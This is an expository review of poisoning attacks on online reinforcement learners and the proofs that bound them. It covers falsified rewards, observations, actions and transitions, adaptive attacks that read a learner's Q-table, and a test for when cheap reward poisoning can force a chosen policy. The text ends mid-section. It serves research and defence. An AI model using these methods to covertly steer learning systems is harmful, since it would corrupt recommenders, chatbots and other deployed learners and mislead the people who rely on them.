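# Adversarial robustness guarantees in online reinforcement learning

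## How online reinforcement learning works and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In online reinforcement learning, the algorithm gathers its own data while it learns, instead of learning from data collected beforehand. Examples include a recommendation system that learns from clicks and a chatbot that learns from its users' reactions.

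Clicks and reactions can be false. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) mentions click fraud in online advertising and patients in clinical trials who do not follow their prescriptions. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release. Research on adversarial robustness studies how much harm someone can do by falsifying such signals on purpose. A guarantee is a mathematical proof about that harm, under stated limits on the falsification. Some guarantees show that the harm to a learning algorithm stays below a certain amount, while others show that a particular attack will always succeed.

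### The learning loop

In a simple example, three squares in a row are numbered 1 to 3. The algorithm, or learner, starts in square 1 and makes three moves. A move left gives a reward of 2 and takes the learner one square to the left, or leaves it in place if it is in square 1. A move right gives a reward of 1 and takes it one square to the right. In square 3, either move gives a reward of 20. After three moves, the learner returns to square 1 and starts again.

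The squares are the states, left and right are the actions, and a run of three moves is an episode. The rule for getting from one state to the next is called the dynamics, or transitions. States, actions, rewards and dynamics together make up the environment, which the literature models as a Markov decision process (MDP). The dynamics are deterministic in this example, but in general they consist of probabilities. An icy floor that made one right move in ten slip would change the dynamics but not the states. In the theorems, T is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, S the number of states and A the number of actions. In the three-square example, H = 3, S = 3 and A = 2.

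A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. "Always left" earns 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 per episode, while "always right" earns 1 + 1 + 20 = 22, the most any policy can earn. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it now and then following a given policy, which is the best policy unless stated otherwise. At the start of an episode, right has a Q-value of 22. Left has a Q-value of 6 because, after moving left first, the learner can no longer reach square 3 with a move remaining. The gap between the two actions is the difference between their Q-values, 22 − 6 = 16.

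Q-values depend on the actions the learner takes afterwards. If the learner goes left at every later opportunity, starting with a right move is worth only 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, which is less than 6. The right-hand route therefore looks bad to a learner that starts on it but doesn't keep going right.

The learner knows none of these numbers at first. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table with an estimate for every state and action, and after each move it corrects one entry:

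new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward received + best estimate in the next state)

where α, the learning rate, sets how far a single experience shifts the entry. Two of the ingredients, the reward and the next state, come from outside. An attacker who controls either of them has a hand on the table.

To fill in the table, the learner must also try actions that look inferior, which is called exploration. A crude method is to move at random one time in ten and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that after the early episodes the learner rates "left" above "right" in every square. It then goes right with probability 1/20 on each move. Since it needs two right moves in a row from the start to reach square 3 in time, it gets there about once in 400 episodes. Many algorithms with proven guarantees instead explore by optimism, choosing the action whose reward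 could plausibly be highest given the data. This leads them to try actions they have not yet tested.

Regret measures what all this costs. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, define it in the usual way, as the sum over all episodes of the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of the policy that the learner actually followed. A learner that always goes left loses 16 per episode, so its regret is 1,600 after 100 episodes and 16,000 after 1,000. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T. It may lose a lot in total, but its average loss per episode goes to zero. (Some papers do away with episodes and let a single run go on forever. They then multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that the total stays finite.)

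### Where the attacker can act

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each step of the interaction between learner and environment into four moments. The environment enters a state, the learner observes it, the environment receives the learner's action, and the learner receives its reward. An attacker between them can interfere at each moment, with different consequences.

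An attacker can falsify the reward. For example, the learner moves right from square 1 and earns 1, but the attacker reports 3. The learner is still in square 2, where it should be. Only its table is wrong, and the damage comes later, when the learner uses the table to choose its moves.

A false observation works faster because it can affect the learner's next move. If the learner is in square 2 and the attacker reports square 1, the learner picks the move it would make in square 1 but makes it from square 2. During training, the learner also records the result in the wrong row of the table.

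An attacker who controls the action channel can make the learner go right when it chooses left. The learner then receives the reward and next square that result from going right, but records them as results of going left. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) gives the example of applying extra force to a steering wheel, so that a car told to turn 90 degrees turns 100. It also shows that editing the learner's record of which action it took has the same effect as swapping the action.

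The last channel is the transition, which determines the state that follows an action. An attacker can actually move the learner to a different state, as in the state attacks of McMahan and colleagues. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) allows the attacker to replace the dynamics for a whole episode. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) considers a milder attack, which leaves the true dynamics unchanged but falsifies the next state in the data the learner collects.

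Sun and colleagues point out that falsifying rewards, observations and actions are quite different attacks in a recommendation system. Faking a click falsifies a reward, raising a teenager's recorded age falsifies an observation, and slipping an extra item into the list of recommendations falsifies an action. An attacker who can falsify one of these may not be able to falsify the others, and which ones the attacker can falsify may determine whether an attack is possible at all. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that when false rewards must stay within a fixed range, there are policies that no amount of reward tampering can force on a learner. An attacker who can also swap the learner's actions can force it to adopt those policies.

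What the attacker knows also matters. A white-box attacker knows the learner's internals, such as its algorithm and current table, and a black-box attacker does not. Knowledge of the environment is separate, though papers often combine the two. Sun and colleagues distinguish three types of attacker. An omniscient attacker knows both the learner and the environment, a monitoring attacker knows the learner but not the environment, and a tapping attacker sees only the stream of states, actions and rewards. In the three-square example, an omniscient attacker knows about the 20 before the learner finds it, while a tapping attacker finds out when the learner does. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) both study attackers who start with almost no knowledge and must learn by observing.

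An attacker may also be adaptive, basing its falsifications on what the learner has done or learned so far. The non-adaptive attacker of Zhang and colleagues looks at the current state, action and next state, and falsifies a given combination of them the same way every time. Their adaptive attacker also reads the learner's Q-table, so it can stop falsifying data about a state once the table contains the error.

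### The supervised case, for contrast

In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a model to examples labelled with the right answers, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. Tampering with this data is called data poisoning. Two surveys, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), describe the attacker's task as a two-level optimisation problem. The inner problem is to train a model on the clean and altered data together. The outer problem is to find the alterations that make that model as harmful as possible, within limits on how much each example may change.

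The attacker has time to refine its altered training examples before the victim's training begins. It can alter some examples, train a copy of the model, measure the damage, and repeat until the result is good enough. If it lacks the victim's data or model, it can use substitutes, though the attack may not carry over to the victim.

Feeding in training examples one at a time makes the attacker's problem harder only if the attacker cannot see later examples. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019), the attacker sees each item as it arrives and knows neither the later items nor the distribution they come from. If the attacker can see the whole stream in advance, the problem reduces to the offline one, as *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) notes. In both cases the stream does not depend on the learner; for example, a spam filter's mistakes today do not affect which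 mail arrives tomorrow.

### Three differences

Sun and colleagues list three ways an online reinforcement learner differs from other targets: future data do not exist yet, data points depend on one another so long-term reward matters, and the dynamics of the environment are unknown. They present all three as difficulties for the attacker, but all three also make defense harder.

An attacker targeting an online learner has no finished data set to optimise against, because the later data does not exist yet. During episode 10, the attacker can falsify that episode's data, but the contents of episode 11 depend on the learner's table after episode 10, its random moves and the attacker's own interference. Zhang, Ma and colleagues therefore regard attacks on a stored batch of experience as the easier problem. Sun and colleagues design their attack to spoil the learner's next update, without planning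 for the distant future.

The defender also can't undo the damage by deleting the corrupted data afterwards. In supervised learning, someone who finds the poisoned examples can delete them and retrain on the rest. But if false rewards in the first few episodes put an online learner off going right, deleting those rewards later leaves a record with almost no visits to square 3, so the evidence that would have corrected the error is missing. Lykouris and colleagues make the same point about standard algorithms, which explore early and so suffer irrevocable damage when an adversary concentrates its corruption in the initial episodes.

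The next difference is that an action affects both the immediate reward and the states the learner reaches later. An attacker that ignores the later states can end up helping the learner. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram in which an attacker tries to reduce the learner's total reward by luring it into the action with the lower immediate reward. That action is the first step towards a state with a much higher reward.

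In the three-square example, the learner is stuck on "always left" and earns about 6 per episode. The attacker sees that moving right from square 1 or 2 earns 1 while moving left earns 2, and concludes that right is the worse action. It therefore adds a false bonus of 2 to every right move from those squares, so that moving right appears to earn 3. Each time the learner tries right, its estimate for that action rises, and it soon prefers right in both squares. It then moves right with probability 0.95 in each square, so two right moves in a row happen in about nine out of ten episodes, up from one in 400. The false bonuses total nearly 4 per episode, and they more than triple the learner's true reward, from about 6 to about 20, which is the full 22 minus what its random moves lose.

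Stopping the attack would not help either. Once the learner has been to square 3 a few times, the honest rewards alone favour going right by 22 to 6. Sun and colleagues report that random falsification sometimes made the learner better in their simulations too.

The same linkage also makes a single error more harmful to the defender. One doctored example in a supervised test set causes at most one wrong answer, whereas one doctored observation can send a reinforcement learner into a state from which it never recovers. Disturbances compound over successive steps, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and an overly strong attack can make the task unsolvable. Proofs from supervised learning also stop working. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) examine a well-known defence that adds random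 noise to a classifier's input. Its proof relies on the attacker's disturbance being independent of the noise. That assumption fails over several steps, because the noise in step 1 affects what happens next, and the attacker sees this before choosing its disturbance for step 2. Sun and colleagues seem right that, for the same effort, an attacker may do more damage to a reinforcement learner than to a supervised one but will find it harder to cause the particular damage it wants.

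The attacker also has to work without knowing the environment's dynamics. With a map of the three squares, it would not have added the bonus. It would have left the rewards for moving left unchanged, waited for the rare episode in which the learner wanders into square 3, and reported a reward of 2 there instead of 20. The detour would then seem to yield 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, less than the 6 for staying left, and the learner would keep going left permanently. This attack requires knowing that the reward in square 3 is the one to hide. Without a map, the attacker has to learn the environment, and practising in it can be prohibitively expensive. Sun and colleagues mention market making, where practice means trading with real money. Their attacker therefore learns only from what the victim experiences.

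The learner also starts without knowing the dynamics, which determine where each action leads. If it goes right from square 2 and receives a report that it landed in square 1, it cannot tell whether the report is false or it slipped on the ice. Lykouris and colleagues identify learning the dynamics as the main challenge that reinforcement learning adds to the bandit problem, a simpler setting with only one state, where corruption was already well understood. Wei and colleagues observe that learners can cope with rewards an adversary chooses at will, provided that the dynamics stay fixed. The situation is very different when the dynamics can be corrupted too.

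### How to measure the attacker's effort

Every guarantee assumes a limit on what the attacker can do, which can be defined in several ways. The per-step limit Δ is the most the attacker may change any single reward. The corruption budget C is the total falsification over the whole run. The corrupted share ε is the fraction of the data that is false, when that fraction stays constant however long learning continues.

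These measures can rank the same two attacks in opposite order. Let the learner in the three squares play 10,000 episodes, once against the attacker with the bonus and once against the attacker with the map:

| | Bonus for going right | Hiding the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one reward | 2 | 18 |
| Total change over 10,000 episodes | about 40,000 | about 450 |
| Share of rewards that are false | about two thirds | under 0.1% |
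| Learner's true reward per episode | about 20 | about 6 |

The attack that works requires a high per-step limit, but it is very small by the other two measures. This is because the attacker interferes only when the learner departs from the policy the attacker wants, which happens about 25 times in 10,000 episodes.

Papers define the budget C differently. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, add up the changes to the rewards that the learner received. Liu and Lai count swapped actions, and Lykouris and colleagues count corrupted episodes. Wei and colleagues have the attacker choose its changes before each episode begins, and they count the largest change in any state and action, whether or not the learner goes there. Under that definition, hiding the 20 takes a large budget, because the attacker has to keep the trap set in all 10,000 episodes and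 each one counts toward C, although the learner walks into the trap only 25 times. So a theorem that an attack succeeds with a small budget and a theorem that a learner withstands low levels of corruption can both be true of the same environment, because they may be counting different things.

The idea of limiting an attacker to a share of the rewards comes from robust statistics. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) assumes that each reward is unaltered with probability 1 − ε, and that with probability ε the attacker replaces it with any number, however large. The attacker cannot choose which rewards to corrupt, but the total corruption grows in proportion to the length of the run.

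### The kinds of guarantee

Under some conditions, an attack provably fails. In the three-square example, if the attacker can shift each reward by at most Δ, a Q-learner that keeps trying every move will in the long run misjudge a three-move total by at most 3Δ. Going right is really worth 22 and going left 6. The attacker can lower the first estimate by at most 3Δ and raise the second by at most 3Δ, so going right still ranks higher as long as 6Δ is less than 16. If Δ is below about 2.67, then, no attacker can keep this learner away from square 3 forever, whatever the attacker's budget or knowledge. A larger gap between the values of good and bad actions would raise this threshold. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove a threshold of this sort for Q-learning with discounted rewards.

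Other theorems establish that an attack must succeed and how much tampering it requires. Liu and Lai prove that an attacker who swaps actions can force any no-regret learner to adopt a target policy of the attacker's choice, provided that every state offers some action worse than the target one. The number of swaps grows more slowly than the number of steps. The attacker intervenes only when the learner departs from the target policy, and makes each departure look bad. A no-regret learner therefore departs less and less often, and the better it learns, the fewer swaps the attacker needs. The latest result in this line, by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, is a test that determines, for one broad class of environments, whether an attack on rewards can succeed with little tampering.

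A proof that an attack fails is more reassuring when it assumes the attacker knows more, because an attacker who fails with that knowledge will also fail without it. Successful attacks are more worrying when they require less knowledge, so one that needs the full dynamics of the environment and a live view of the learner's table may provably succeed and still pose no practical threat.

A third group of results gives upper bounds on the regret of learners designed to withstand corruption. When there are few enough states to list in a table, Wei and colleagues obtain regret of order √T + C, where T is the number of episodes and C is the total amount of corruption, which the learner does not need to know in advance. Regret is measured against the best policy under the true rewards and dynamics, so doing well on a task the attacker has faked does not satisfy the bound. The √T term is roughly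 the regret of learning without corruption, and the C term is the regret that corruption adds. If C grows more slowly than T, the average regret per episode still goes to zero. If the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the episodes, C grows in proportion to T and the learner keeps incurring regret in every episode.

When a fixed share ε of the rewards is corrupted, it makes more sense to measure how accurate the final Q-values are. After n observations, the error in Maity and Mitra's 2025 estimates has one term that shrinks like 1/√n and another of order √ε that never goes away. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order √ε. Because of the square root, cutting the share of false rewards a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, lowers this remaining error only tenfold. They assume that the learner collects its data with a fixed policy that ignores what it has learned so far. This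 assumption removes much of the problem of missing future data, because the attacker can spoil the estimates but cannot steer the learner away from the states it needs to visit. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) extends the approach to false state observations.

Certificates apply to a policy after training, when the attacker can no longer change the policy but can still change its observations. Kumar and colleagues certify that the expected total reward over an episode stays above a stated minimum for every sequence of disturbances to the observations within an overall size limit, including sequences that adapt to the policy's previous actions. The certificate allows individual actions to change, which makes sense in a game such as Pong, where the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is at the far end. The minimum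 holds only for one policy in one environment, and if that policy was trained on poisoned rewards, the certificate applies to the behaviour it learned from them.

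## Proofs of when false rewards can force a chosen policy

An attacker can't choose all its false rewards in advance, because an online learner's later data does not exist yet. The attacker instead needs a rule for what to report in each situation. Finding the best rule is a control problem, the kind that reinforcement learning is designed to solve.

### Attacking as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard formulated the attack as a control problem in 2019, for learners that receive a stream of data without influencing it. The state is the learner's current model together with the data item that has just arrived, and the action is the altered item the attacker passes on. Each step carries one penalty for how far the model is from what the attacker wants and another for how much the attacker changed the item. The attacker estimates the distribution of future items from those it has seen,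 plans a series of alterations using that estimate, carries out only the first, and then plans again.

In one simulation, the learner tracks two cluster centres in a stream of numbers scattered around −1 and +1. The centres start at −2 and +2, and the attacker wants them at −3 and +3. With no attack, the total discounted cost over 500 items is 3,643. A greedy attacker, who minimises the cost of each step separately, reduces it only to 3,372. A planning attacker reaches 1,265, and an attacker who sees the whole stream in advance reaches 1,256. So on this problem, most of the reduction comes from planning, and knowing the future data helps very little. The greedy attacker fails because a large alteration never lowers the cost within one step by more than it adds. The planning attacker makes large alterations early and then needs only small ones to hold the centres in place.

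A reinforcement learner influences its data, so the attacker's control problem needs a larger state. Zhang, Ma and colleagues include the learner's current state, its action, the next state, the true reward and the learner's whole Q-table. Together with the attacker's falsification, these determine the probabilities of everything that follows, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the learner as part of the environment. The attacker may shift each reward by at most Δ. It incurs a penalty of 1 for every step at which a non-target action has the highest value in the Q-table for any state the attacker cares about. The attack is feasible if the expected total penalty is finite.

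The problem is easier to state than to solve. The table for the three-square example has only six entries, but if each entry could take 100 values, there would be 100⁶, or a trillion, possible tables.

The attacker's problem is far easier when the victim has stopped learning. McMahan and colleagues prove that an attacker can compute the best attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time if the rewards take finitely many values or the attacker doesn't change them. They treat each of the four moments when an attacker can interfere as a separate step in the attacker's decision process, so the attacker only has to remember what happened since the current time step began. In their example, a victim crosses a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava, and the attacker can act only in two unguarded corners. The victim earns 3 without interference, −100 when the attacker falsifies its position, and −160 when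 the attacker swaps its moves.

McMahan and colleagues extend this to victims that remember a limited history. Computing the best attack then takes time polynomial in the size of the victim's policy, written as a list of what it does after each history. A Q-learner is formally such a victim, since its table is a function of everything it has experienced. But its list would need an entry for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. The useful proofs for learners therefore establish which attacks can work at all, without computing the best one.

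### How far false rewards can move a Q-table

The main result of Zhang, Ma and colleagues is that no attack strategy can push a standard Q-learner's Q-table further than Δ/(1 − γ) from the true values in the long run, where γ is the discount factor. The learner takes a random action with a fixed probability.

The proof compares the victim with two imaginary learners that start with the same table and go through the same states and actions. One receives the true reward plus Δ and the other receives the true reward minus Δ. In a Q-learning update, raising the old entry, the reward or the best estimate in the next state never lowers the new entry. So after every update, each entry in the victim's table lies between the corresponding entries in the other two tables.

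Those two learners are easy to analyse, because their rewards are the honest ones shifted by a constant, and the usual convergence theorem for Q-learning applies to them. Adding Δ to every reward adds

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ)

to every Q-value, and subtracting it does the reverse. The victim's entries therefore end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true ones, give or take an error that goes to zero. The victim's own table need not settle down at all. An attacker who adds Δ to every reward reaches the bound, so nobody can improve it.

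The argument requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state forever. The learning rate must also shrink slowly enough that the rates add up to infinity, but fast enough that their squares add up to a finite number.

From here the thresholds take a line each. If two actions in the same state have a gap of g, the attacker can narrow it by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), so their order survives if

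Δ < (1 − γ)g/2.

If this holds for the smallest gap in the environment between a best action and the next best, the learner eventually finds the optimal policy despite the attack. If it holds only for the largest gap that the attacker has to overturn, the learner may choose the wrong action in some states, but the attacker still can't force the whole target policy.

To show that attacks succeed above some limit, Zhang, Ma and colleagues work backwards from the table the attacker would like to see. They take the true Q-values and, in the states the attacker cares about, raise the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower the others by the same amount. Every table of optimal Q-values belongs to exactly one set of rewards, because the reward for an action must equal its Q-value minus γ times the expected best Q-value in the next state. The attacker reports those rewards. Each differs from the true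 reward by at most Δ/(1 + γ) on account of the entry itself, plus γΔ/(1 + γ) on account of the next state, which makes Δ in total. The target action overtakes its rival once 2Δ/(1 + γ) exceeds the gap, so the attack succeeds if

Δ > (1 + γ)g/2,

where g is the largest gap to overturn.

If γ = 0.9 and every gap equals 1, attacks fail when Δ is below 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 and succeed when it is above 1.9 × 1/2 = 0.95. The theorems don't cover values of Δ between these limits, which differ by a factor of 19. This factor is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), so it grows as the learner gives more weight to future rewards, reaching 199 at γ = 0.99.

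This range is wide because gaps alone don't determine what an attacker can do. Three tiny environments show it, all with γ = 0.9 and a single gap of 1:

- A fork leads to two long roads that never meet again. The left road pays 1 at the start and nothing afterwards, and the right road pays nothing. The attacker can lower every reward on the left road and raise every reward on the right one. Each change accumulates to 10Δ, so the right road looks better once 20Δ exceeds 1, which means any Δ above 0.05.
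- There is one state with two actions, which pay 1 and 0 and both lead back to it. Whatever the attacker does to later rewards benefits both actions equally. Only the immediate rewards count, and the attacker needs 2Δ > 1, or Δ above 0.5.
- The learner can leave, which pays 10 and ends the episode, or stay, which pays nothing and gives it the same choice again. Staying once and then leaving is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the gap is 1. But the attacker wants the learner to stay forever, which is truly worth 0. With false rewards it looks like 10Δ, against 10 − Δ for leaving, so the attacker needs Δ above 10/11, or about 0.91.

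These figures apply to non-adaptive attackers, who falsify the reward for a given action in the same way every time. In any known environment, the exact limit for such attackers can be computed by solving an optimisation problem that Huang and Zhu formulated in 2019. Zhang, Ma and colleagues note that this limit lies below their upper threshold. They offer only experiments for adaptive attackers. Their test environment is a chain of five squares with thresholds of 0.0069 and 0.132. All the attacks they tried succeeded at Δ = 0.1, which is inside the unproved range between those thresholds.

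The lower threshold also suggests that designing the rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin could serve as a defence. This helps if the attacker's limit is a fixed quantity. If the limit is instead a share of the largest reward, such as 20%, multiplying all the rewards by ten does not help.

### Why it pays to watch the learner

A non-adaptive attack above the threshold eventually works, but it can take a very long time. In the five-square chain, reaching the goal at the right-hand end adds 1 to the learner's reward, each move subtracts 0.1, and the learner starts next to the goal. The attacker wants the learner to go right in every square except the leftmost, where it should keep walking into the wall.

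The learner can learn this about the leftmost square only by reaching it, but the rest of the target policy leads it away. A learner that prefers going right and moves at random one time in ten goes left on one move in 20. On average it needs 20 moves to get one square to the left of the start, 420 to get two squares, 8,040 to get three and 152,840 to get four. Each additional square multiplies the wait by about 19. A non-adaptive attacker cannot avoid this delay, because its false rewards create the same preferences throughout.

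An adaptive attacker can temporarily teach the learner behavior that contradicts the target policy but helps the attack. The "fast adaptive attack" of Zhang, Ma and colleagues begins with the target state furthest from the start. It teaches the learner the shortest route there, then the target action in that state. It then moves to the next furthest target state, preserving the target actions the learner has already learned. In the chain, the attacker first teaches the learner to go left everywhere, gets it to bump into the wall, and then teaches it to go right in the other squares one by one, working back towards the goal.

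Each of these lessons takes only a few visits because the attacker reads the Q-table. It computes the false reward that, after the update, will put the desired action's Q-value just above those of the other actions, or an undesired action's Q-value just below that of the desired action.

For k target states, Zhang, Ma and colleagues bound the expected number of steps that the learner spends off target by

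kSAH/(1 − p) + (A/(1 − p)) × (A/p)ᵏ × D,

where p is the probability of a random move and D is the longest expected journey between two states when the learner heads straight for its destination apart from random moves. In grid worlds D is at most of order S². If the episodes are no longer than a multiple of S, the bound is then polynomial in the number of states, against a bound for the non-adaptive attack that can be exponential.

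The bound is polynomial only if the number of target states, k, is small. With two actions and p = 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20, so k can grow only logarithmically with S. An attacker who wants to control the learner's behaviour in every state therefore has no polynomial guarantee. The bound also requires Δ to be large enough that the attacker never needs to change a reward by more than it is allowed. No formula gives the required Δ, but in simulations of the five-square chain it was 1, over seven times the threshold for the non-adaptive attack.

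The change in reward the attacker needs also depends on the learning rate α. To close a given shortfall in one update, the attacker must change the reward by the shortfall divided by α. The experiments set α to 0.9, which favors the attacker. With α = 0.01, the attacker would need changes 90 times as large, or more visits.

Non-adaptive attacks can take exponential time, as in the chain example, but they don't always. The proof gives only an upper bound on their duration. A non-adaptive attack is much easier when the target policy itself leads the learner through all the target states.

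The difference in simulation is still large. In the five-square chain, the non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2 left the learner off target for 9,430 of 100,000 steps, while the fast adaptive attack with Δ = 1 needed about 30 steps. The larger limit explains part of that difference. But when both kinds of attacker had Δ = 2 on chains of 3 to 12 squares, the time still grew exponentially with chain length for the best non-adaptive attack found and only linearly for the adaptive ones. At Δ = 0.1, reading the table gave the attacker no advantage.

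Zhang, Ma and colleagues also tried to solve the attacker's control problem directly by training a deep reinforcement learning algorithm to attack. On its own, the algorithm failed to establish all the target actions in each of four experiments, apparently because it seldom encountered the rarer target states. When it started from the hand-designed fast adaptive attack and learned corrections, it outperformed that attack. It reduced the time from 30 steps to 13 on the chain, and from about 1,000 to about 500 on a 10 × 10 grid with a harder target.

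### A test for cheap attacks

All these results limit how much the attacker can change each reward, but not the total change. The attack behind the upper threshold raises the rewards of the target actions, so the attacker has to keep changing rewards at every step, even long after the learner has adopted the target policy. An attacker who is penalized for each change, or who fears detection, would want to stop by then.

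Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable, for a given target policy, if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of the T episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T. They call all other environments intrinsically robust. Their ICML 2026 paper gives a test that determines exactly which linear MDPs are attackable.

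In a linear MDP, d numbers called features describe each action in each state. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them. An environment with few enough states to list in a table is a special case, with a separate feature for each combination of state and action. In general, actions share features, so experience with one action gives information about others.

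This matters even in single-step episodes. Suppose the learner chooses between a full dose of a drug and half a dose, and the benefit is proportional to the dose, at 0.8 for the full dose and 0.4 for the half. The attacker wants the learner to choose the half dose. To avoid falsifying rewards forever, the attacker must report the true 0.4 whenever the learner chooses it. But a learner that knows the benefit is proportional to the dose can infer from those reports that a full dose is worth 0.8.

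Lying about the full dose's reward doesn't help the attacker much. If the attacker reports a reward of 0 for 1,000 full doses while the learner also gives 9,000 half doses, the best-fitting slope drops from 0.8 to about 0.55, and the full dose still looks twice as good as the half dose. The half dose looks better only if the slope is negative, which requires the attacker to falsify rewards by a total of at least 0.2 for every half dose given. The total falsification needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

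Suppose two unrelated drugs give rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, and each has its own feature. The attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner tries the better drug, and reports the worse drug's rewards honestly. The learner can't infer anything about the better drug from those honest reports, so it tries that drug less and less often, and the attacker has to falsify rewards less and less often.

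The general test is an optimisation problem. Write φ(s, a) for the features of action a in state s, θₕ for the true reward weights at step h, and π† for the target policy. The unknowns are a set of false weights θ′ₕ and a margin m. The problem is to make m as large as possible under three constraints:

- Margin: Q′(s, π†(s)) ≥ m + Q′(s, a) for every other action a, where Q′ is the Q-value under the false weights.
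- Zero cost: φ(s, π†(s)) · θ′ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ.
- Size: the length of the vector θ′ₕ is at most √d.

At every step and in every state that the target policy can reach, the margin constraint makes the target action look strictly best, and the zero-cost constraint keeps the reported rewards truthful whenever the learner takes that action. The size constraint keeps the false rewards within the bounds that linear MDP theory assumes. Because the size constraint is quadratic and convex and the others are linear, standard software can find the largest m. The environment is attackable if that m is positive and robust if it is zero or negative.

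For the two doses, the zero-cost constraint forces the false slope to equal the true one, so m = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. For the unrelated drugs, reporting 0 for the better one already gives m = 0.4. For one-step episodes, the test agrees with a condition that Wang, Xu and Wang proved for linear bandits in 2022. The test also gives m = −0.1, and therefore robustness, for a two-step environment that earlier work built to show that bounded false rewards can't force every policy.

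After a deviation, Q′ must count the best continuation available to the learner. The paper's appendix instead has the learner return to the target policy, which gives the wrong answer in the three-square example. With "always left" as the target, moving right once and then going left earns 5, which is less than the 6 for always going left. The true rewards would therefore pass the test with a margin of 1 and no attack, although a no-regret learner would soon find that going right every time earns 22. Counting the best continuation corrects this and keeps the constraint convex. The attacker can then pass the test by hiding the reward of 20 in square 3, which the target policy never visits.

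### Why the test works

If the largest m is positive, the attacker uses the false weights that achieve it, and the argument is similar to the one for Liu and Lai's swapped actions. The attacker falsifies rewards only when the learner deviates from the target policy, yet the learner's experience is the same as in a fixed environment with the false weights. In that environment the target policy is best and each deviation adds at least m to the learner's regret, so the regret limits how often the learner can deviate. If the regret is 1,000 after a million episodes and m is 0.1, the learner deviates in at most about 10,000 episodes, or 1% of them. Each false reward differs from the true one by a bounded amount, so the total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows no faster than the regret, which for many standard learners is of order √T.

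Proving the other direction, that an environment is robust, is harder. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues must produce one no-regret learner that resists every attack that uses little reward corruption. They choose LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs, which estimates Q-values by least squares and explores by optimism. They then suppose that such an attack works on this learner and derive a contradiction.

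If the attack works, the learner follows the target policy in nearly all episodes and visits every state and action on the target policy's path a number of times proportional to T. The attacker's total change to the rewards is much smaller than T, so the average change per visit goes to zero. The proof then works back from the last step of the episode to show that the learner's estimates along this path approach the true values.

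In episodes where the learner follows the target policy, its estimates for the target actions must be at least as high as those for the alternatives. The proof splits the learner's weights into two parts. The part that affects the target's features equals its true value in the limit, so the false rewards can have a lasting effect only on the other part. Recombining the parts gives false weights that satisfy the zero-cost constraint and make the target look at least as good as every alternative. These weights give a margin of at least zero, so the largest m can't be negative. A separate, shorter argument covers m = 0, where the attacker can produce a tie but not a strict preference.

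The proof has to keep the learner's weights small to satisfy the size constraint, so it makes the penalty on large weights grow like √t over the episodes, whereas the standard algorithm keeps it constant. The modified learner is still no-regret, but its regret bound grows like T^(3/4), which is worse than √T. The paper therefore slightly overstates its result by presenting it as robustness of an ordinary, unprotected algorithm.

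The term "intrinsically robust" also overstates the theorem. An environment counts as attackable only if attacks that need little corruption exist against every no-regret learner, so one resistant learner is enough to make it robust, though others may remain vulnerable. In the dose example, a learner that ignores the proportionality and keeps a separate average for each dose is also no-regret, but an attacker can steer it to the target dose with little corruption by reporting 0 for every full dose, as with the unrelated drugs. Protection therefore requires both the shared features and a learner that uses them. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues attribute robustness to the geometry of the learning problem, which is right as long as the learner's knowledge of that geometry counts as part of the problem.

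### The test on learned representations

Few realistic tasks come with features that make them linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues train a neural network to find features under which a task is approximately linear, then apply the test to the result. They use three standard control tasks and FrozenLake, a small grid world. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot is meant to run forwards, but the attacker wants it to run backwards. In MountainCar, the attacker wants a car to climb the hill on the left instead of the one on the right. In Pendulum, the attacker wants the learner to hold a pole out sideways instead of balancing it upright.

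Training the network involves chance, so different runs on the same task produce different features, some of which the test labels attackable and others robust. For each task, the experiment used 100 representations with each label. The attacker knew the features and weights and had up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the outcome matched the label.
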